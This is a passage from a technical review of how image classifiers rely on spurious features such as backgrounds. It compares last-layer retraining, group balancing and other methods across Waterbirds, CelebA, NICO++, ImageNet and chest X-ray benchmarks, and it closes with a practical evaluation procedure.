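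At 100% correlation, BAP loses almost no accuracy and beats the control by 16 to 20 points. A last layer fitted to perfectly correlated data can use any background information that remains in the features. BAP seems to have removed most of this information, while the control left enough to lower accuracy.

The 100% figure needs a qualification because BAP takes its cutouts from CUB and its scenes from Places, the same two collections that Waterbirds comes from. Its encoder is therefore trained on many unlabeled images of waterbirds on land. Zaazou and Thomas describe the result as the first above 90% under perfect correlation. It is impressive, but the methods in the first two rows were not trained on such images. The control was, and it reached 71.4%, so these images explain a large part of the improvement.

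With BAP, CLIP came within three points of its result with the full setup using only 50 cutouts, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds. Rough cutouts also worked, with scores of about 90%, but using the rectangle around each bird lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.5%.

The anchors are essential. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with one random vector per class, the encoder still learned to ignore backgrounds and reached 90.2% on pasted test images. But it scored only 11.7% on a task with real photographs, because training with the random targets had destroyed most of its information about the objects.

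With proper anchors, the benefit carried over to photographs. In one test, every car in the training data was on grass and every truck was on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, even though the cutouts used in BAP included other vehicles but no trucks. BAP also makes the encoder worse at recognizing backgrounds, which matters if the encoder is used for other tasks.

Unlike DFR, BAP requires someone to know in advance that the background is the problem and to be able to separate it from the object. Zaazou and Thomas say BAP would not work on CelebA, where the spurious feature is part of the face.

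## Deciding whether a benchmark result carries over to other data

Someone with a new dataset usually has to choose a method based on scores from other datasets. This works only if the methods would rank in roughly the same order on the new data, and their order often differs between existing benchmarks. DFR does very well on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it adds little on several other datasets and made performance worse on one.

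### Four ways the groups can differ

Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, SubpopBench. They ran 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained with the best combination using three random seeds.

They write the probability of label y for an input x as a product of three terms:

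$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

Here a is an attribute such as the background. The first term is the evidence from the core feature, the second is what the attribute adds, and the third is how common the label is. Changes to the last two terms give four basic kinds of shift:

- Spurious correlation: the attribute goes with the label in training but not in the test data.
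- Attribute imbalance: some values of the attribute are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: some values of the attribute occur only in the test data.

A dataset can have both class imbalance and a spurious correlation. In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1. That ratio is the product of a factor of 3.3 from the rarity of the waterbird label and a factor of 19 from the background. On CelebA, non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, with a factor of 5.7 from the label and 8.5 from gender. Class imbalance therefore accounts for a larger share of the disparity on CelebA than on Waterbirds.

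### Scores with and without group labels

The table gives SubpopBench's worst-group accuracies for seven methods. LISA trains on blended pairs of images, and cRT refits the last layer on the training set.

| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, none | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| JTT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 48.3% |
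| Group DRO | 78.6% | 73.1% | 89.0% | 68.3% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 71.9% | 89.7% | 69.6% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 77.5% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| cRT | 79.7% | 76.3% | 87.2% | 69.6% |
| DFR | 91.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 73.7% |

The scores with group labels are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best each method could do.

When group labels are unavailable, methods that need them balance the classes instead, so DFR becomes class-balanced retraining. With this change, DFR lost only two points on Waterbirds, where the validation set already has balanced backgrounds, but almost 17 on CelebA, where it fell to 73.7%. LaBonte and colleagues also got 73.7% on CelebA with class-balanced retraining, unusually close agreement for this field.

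### Balancing the last layer helps with two kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues also balanced the feature extractor and the last layer separately. They sorted the datasets by dominant shift and measured the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
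| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

These results support last-layer retraining for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but give no reason to expect much from it in other settings. Yang and colleagues also conclude that ERM's features aren't good enough under attribute imbalance, but a gain of 1.1 points, averaged over a few datasets, is weak evidence for that. The result for attribute generalization is less surprising, because no weighting can make up for images missing from the training set.

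### Choosing a model by its worst class

Without group labels, one can still compute accuracy for each class and keep the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues tested this worst-class accuracy as a rule for when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with the best stopping point on the test set.

| Rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Mean of 12 datasets |
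|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy is clearly the better rule, and it needs no extra annotation. But it works mainly by ruling out models that do poorly on a rare label, and it can miss reliance on a spurious feature within a label. Suppose network A correctly classifies 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, network B correctly classifies 86% and 80%, and both are less accurate on the blond label than on the non-blond label. CelebA's validation set has 2,874 blond women and only 182 blond men, so accuracy on the blond label is 87.0% for A and 85.6% for B. Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore means choosing A, even though B is twice as accurate on blond men.

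This can't easily happen on Waterbirds, because both waterbird groups have equal weight in its balanced validation set. The 5.0-point loss on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 6.3, is a better guide to results on naturally skewed data.

### Higher worst-group accuracy can mean lower precision

A classifier's precision on a label is the share of its predictions of that label that are correct, and its worst-case precision is its lowest precision on any label. On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.4%, but worst-case precision fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. Together with the average accuracies, these figures imply that DFR correctly identified roughly 60 more of the 2,660 blond people in the test set but wrongly called about 700 more people blond.

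The same trade-off matters more in medicine. On CheXpert, where the task is to recognize X-rays with no finding, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 71.7%, but worst-case precision fell from 37.6% to 27.6%. That precision is almost certainly for the rarer label, "no finding". If so, more than 70% of the patients the retrained classifier labeled healthy had a finding.

Most of this loss probably comes from the classifier's threshold for choosing between the labels. DFR barely changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUC went from 0.984 to 0.979 on CelebA and from 0.848 to 0.855 on CheXpert. A team that needs high precision can therefore move the threshold, though the classifier would then do somewhat worse on the group that the retraining was meant to help.

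Yang and colleagues call the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision fundamental, but in their own Waterbirds results, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. Half of the landbirds in that test set are on water, so a classifier that stops labeling them as waterbirds improves on both measures. A team that tested only on Waterbirds would therefore not see the trade-off that appeared on CheXpert.

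### First on Waterbirds, second to last on NICO++

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published SubpopBench scores across datasets. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of 60 kinds of objects, animals and plants in six contexts such as grass or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, and the second worst on NICO++, with 23.7%.

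Across the 19 methods with published scores on both Waterbirds and CelebA, the correlation between the two is about −0.15, and leaving out DFR changes it to about +0.18. With so few methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The two rankings look unrelated, so one is little help in predicting the other, but there is no good evidence that they are opposed.

The worst-group scores on NICO++ are also very noisy. Each combination of object and context was supposed to have 50 test images, but some groups must have fewer, because some methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with 50 images. In a group of 12, a score of 30% has a standard error of 13 points, and the worst-group score is the minimum over about 350 groups. Without group labels, DFR scored 38.0% on NICO++, the highest of any method.

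Noise in a tiny group can't fully explain the NICO++ result, because with group labels DFR also lowered average accuracy from 84.5% to 75.6% on more than 17,000 test images. The new layer probably had too little data. DFR replaced a layer trained on 62,657 images with one fitted to at most 8,726, and the new layer had to separate 60 classes. With group labels, the method with the highest worst-group accuracy on NICO++ was cRT, which refits the last layer on the larger training set and reached 43.3%.

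### Three requirements for a useful benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

1. Standard training must fail on it. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
2. It must tell methods apart. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. It must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

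The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Theirs is K, which compares ordinary training with training that gives every group the same total weight:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

The X are the test images from the worst group, and the Y are their correct labels. M_RW is the reweighted network, and M_ERM is the ordinary one. K is high if M_RW gives the correct labels a much higher probability than M_ERM does.

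Suppose the group has three images. ERM gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.02, and the reweighted network gives them 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The logs of the three ratios are −0.12, 1.10 and 3.22, with a mean of 1.40. The third image contributes most of the total, so K depends heavily on ERM's highly confident errors.

K is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.47 for NICO++. These values only make sense as averages per image, because a total of 1.32 over 642 images would mean almost no change per image. If they are averages and use natural logarithms, reweighting typically makes the correct label 3.7 times as probable on Waterbirds, 11 times as probable on CelebA and about 0.6 times as probable on NICO++.

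Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements. ERM's accuracy varies across groups by 12.7 points on Waterbirds and 23.6 on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy varies across methods by 5.3 and 13.9 points. Bell and colleagues also keep NICO++ among the valid benchmarks because ERM's accuracy varies by 11.1 points there. But its negative K means reliance on the context isn't the main difficulty, so a method's rank on NICO++ is weak evidence of how well it handles a spurious feature.

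The third test somewhat favors Waterbirds, which scores highest on it. Bell and colleagues had added Citybirds, a near copy with the same kind of pasted birds on urban and rural backgrounds. Citybirds has the same K as Waterbirds, so Waterbirds was bound to have one similar benchmark whose results agreed with its own.

They also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because a task built on a binary gender label assigned by annotators can reinforce harmful views about gender.

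### What K measures, and what it misses

A common alternative to K is mutual information, which measures how strongly the label and the attribute are associated in the data, but not whether a network can use the attribute. When Bell and colleagues covered the backgrounds of Waterbirds with noise, K fell while mutual information stayed the same. When they covered the birds instead, K rose. Computing K with group DRO instead of reweighting gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions, but K became unreliable when they corrupted the group labels.

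Combining their K values with SubpopBench's scores shows a useful pattern. The scores are worst-group accuracies, with group labels where the dataset has them.

| Dataset | K | ERM | DFR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 62.6% | 90.4% | +27.8 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 50.2% | 71.7% | +21.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 69.1% | 91.0% | +21.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 82.6% | 85.4% | +2.8 |
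| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 81.0% | 78.5% | −2.5 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 37.6% | 23.7% | −13.9 |

DFR helped a lot where K was above 1 and had little effect or did harm where K was near zero or below. This pattern partly follows from K's definition, because K measures how much balancing the groups helps. For the same reason, a team can use K to decide whether balancing is worth pursuing.

K measures the difference between the group-balanced network and ERM, but it doesn't identify the cause. On CheXpert, the attributes are race and gender, and their mutual information with the label is below 0.001, so there is almost no correlation to exploit. Yet K is slightly higher than on Waterbirds. The explanation must be class imbalance, because one label covers about 90% of the images and reweighting the groups also balances the labels. Comparing the group-balanced network with a class-balanced one, instead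 of with ERM, would remove most of this effect.

The K value for ImageNetBG has a different flaw. This dataset has no background labels, so reweighting uses the classes instead, which are already the same size. The two networks in the formula are then nearly identical, so K must be close to zero however much they rely on backgrounds.

### Does the most similar benchmark pick the best method?

Bell and colleagues suggest computing K on the new dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with two simpler rules, which were to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks (resampling the groups).

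Choosing the method that did best on the closest benchmark gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But mean worst-group accuracy over the eight was 71.8% with this rule, compared with 72.3% for always resampling and 71.5% for always using group DRO. The rule's largest failure was on MetaShift, where it led to using LISA, which got 72.3%, while resampling got 80.0%. The closest benchmark to MetaShift was still very different from it, with a K of 0.80 compared with MetaShift's 0.18.

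The selection rule therefore improves little on a sensible default. Computing K also requires group labels and a reweighted network, and a team that has both can instead compare a few methods on its own data.

### ImageNet: backgrounds and textures

ImageNetBG comes from ImageNet-9, the nine-class collection on which Kirichenko and colleagues found that last-layer retraining does reduce reliance on the background. The difference is that SubpopBench had only ordinary photographs for retraining, while Kirichenko and colleagues used images with the objects pasted onto random backgrounds.

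A last layer fitted to 45,000 ordinary images classified about 92% of test images correctly when only the object was visible and 86% when the object was on a random background. The features were evidently good enough to recognize the objects, but the backgrounds lowered accuracy. Refitting the layer on images with random backgrounds improved both scores. It also improved accuracy on objects placed in front of paintings, even though the layer's training data included no such images. Refitting on a mixture of ordinary and random backgrounds kept most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

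Reliance on texture is harder to correct. The next table compares retraining the last layer with training the whole network, using ordinary ImageNet images, "stylized" versions which have the textures of paintings, or both. The shape column gives the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that the network classifies by shape. ImageNet-R contains unusual renderings of objects, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs.

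| What was trained, and on which images | Shape | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Last layer, stylized | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Last layer, both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, stylized | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network, both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

Training the whole network only on stylized images raised its shape bias to 81.4%, far higher than retraining the last layer did. When the training data also included ordinary images, the shape bias was 34.7%, only four points higher than with last-layer retraining. The two approaches also performed about equally on ImageNet-R, though training the whole network did clearly better on corrupted photographs.

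### Satellite images and chest X-rays

Satellite photographs and X-rays look very different from the images in ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a network therefore has to learn the relevant features from the dataset itself, while on Waterbirds it can reuse features from pretraining. Last-layer retraining helped little on their X-rays, where they had no complete set of groups to balance. Balancing the satellite photographs by world region gives rarer regions more weight but doesn't directly break a link between region and label.

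SubpopBench also reports X-ray results on MIMIC-CXR, with groups defined by race and gender. DFR and ERM both scored 68.9% on the worst group, while group DRO reached 74.4%. This is a case of attribute imbalance, where balancing the last layer wouldn't be expected to help. The large gain on CheXpert didn't require group labels. Class-balanced retraining scored 75.8% there, compared with 71.7% for DFR with group labels.

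The closest match to the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is CXRMultisite, in which 90% of the pneumonia cases come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. ERM had an average accuracy of 98.3% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Its class-balanced accuracy was 50.0% and its worst-case precision was zero, so the network was classifying every patient as healthy. Its average accuracy was still high because fewer than 2% of the patients had pneumonia. The zero worst-group accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the network learned a shortcut. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 22.2%, and the best method, a reweighted form of cRT, reached 27.8%, but both are too low to be useful in a hospital.

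### Newer benchmarks

Waterbirds and CelebA remain standard benchmarks. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) evaluates its method on both, along with two text datasets and a version of CheXpert with no specified spurious feature. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses Waterbirds and Spawrious, a newer dataset of images of four dog breeds on different backgrounds. It warns that the Spawrious paper and its official code name some of the difficulty levels differently, so two papers can report results for the same level but use different data.

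Other recent work questions whether such benchmarks suit models that answer questions about images. According to *SpurLens* (2025), a model that was never trained on Waterbirds hasn't learned the correlation built into the dataset, and may fail because the pasted birds look odd. All the models tested in *SpurLens* still did worse when the background conflicted with the bird. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that the older benchmarks cover few spurious correlations and assume that someone already knows what they are. The second objection also applies to K and to every method that uses group labels.

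### A procedure for new data

1. List every feature that might be spurious, including the source of each image, and label a random sample for all of them. Have a second person check the rare groups, where label errors do the most damage.
2. Train one network with ERM, one with balanced classes and one with balanced groups. Compute K for the group-balanced network against each of the other two. If only the comparison with ERM gives a high value, the problem is class imbalance, and group labels may be unnecessary. A retrained last layer is a cheap stand-in for the group-balanced network, though Bell and colleagues did not test it in that role.
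3. If both values are near zero, first make sure that the group labels are reliable and that every group has training images. If they are and it does, look for another cause, such as too little data or a change of equipment.
4. Choose the benchmark for comparison by more than K. It should have a similar number of classes, a similar label balance and held-out data that are about as skewed. For most naturally collected data, CelebA is a closer match than Waterbirds.
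5. Run resampling, reweighting and DFR on the new data before trying anything more elaborate. With many classes and few held-out images, include cRT.
6. Report precision for each label and the AUC next to worst-group accuracy, and set the threshold according to what each kind of error costs.
7. Measure accuracy for every combination of the suspected features, before and after the repair. SubpopBench considers one attribute at a time, and Yang and colleagues warn that reducing reliance on one can increase reliance on another. UrbanCars, with its two spurious features, is one benchmark that can reveal this. If two independent features each match the label 95% of the time, only about five images in a random sample of 2,000 will conflict with both, so someone will have to collect more of those images on purpose.
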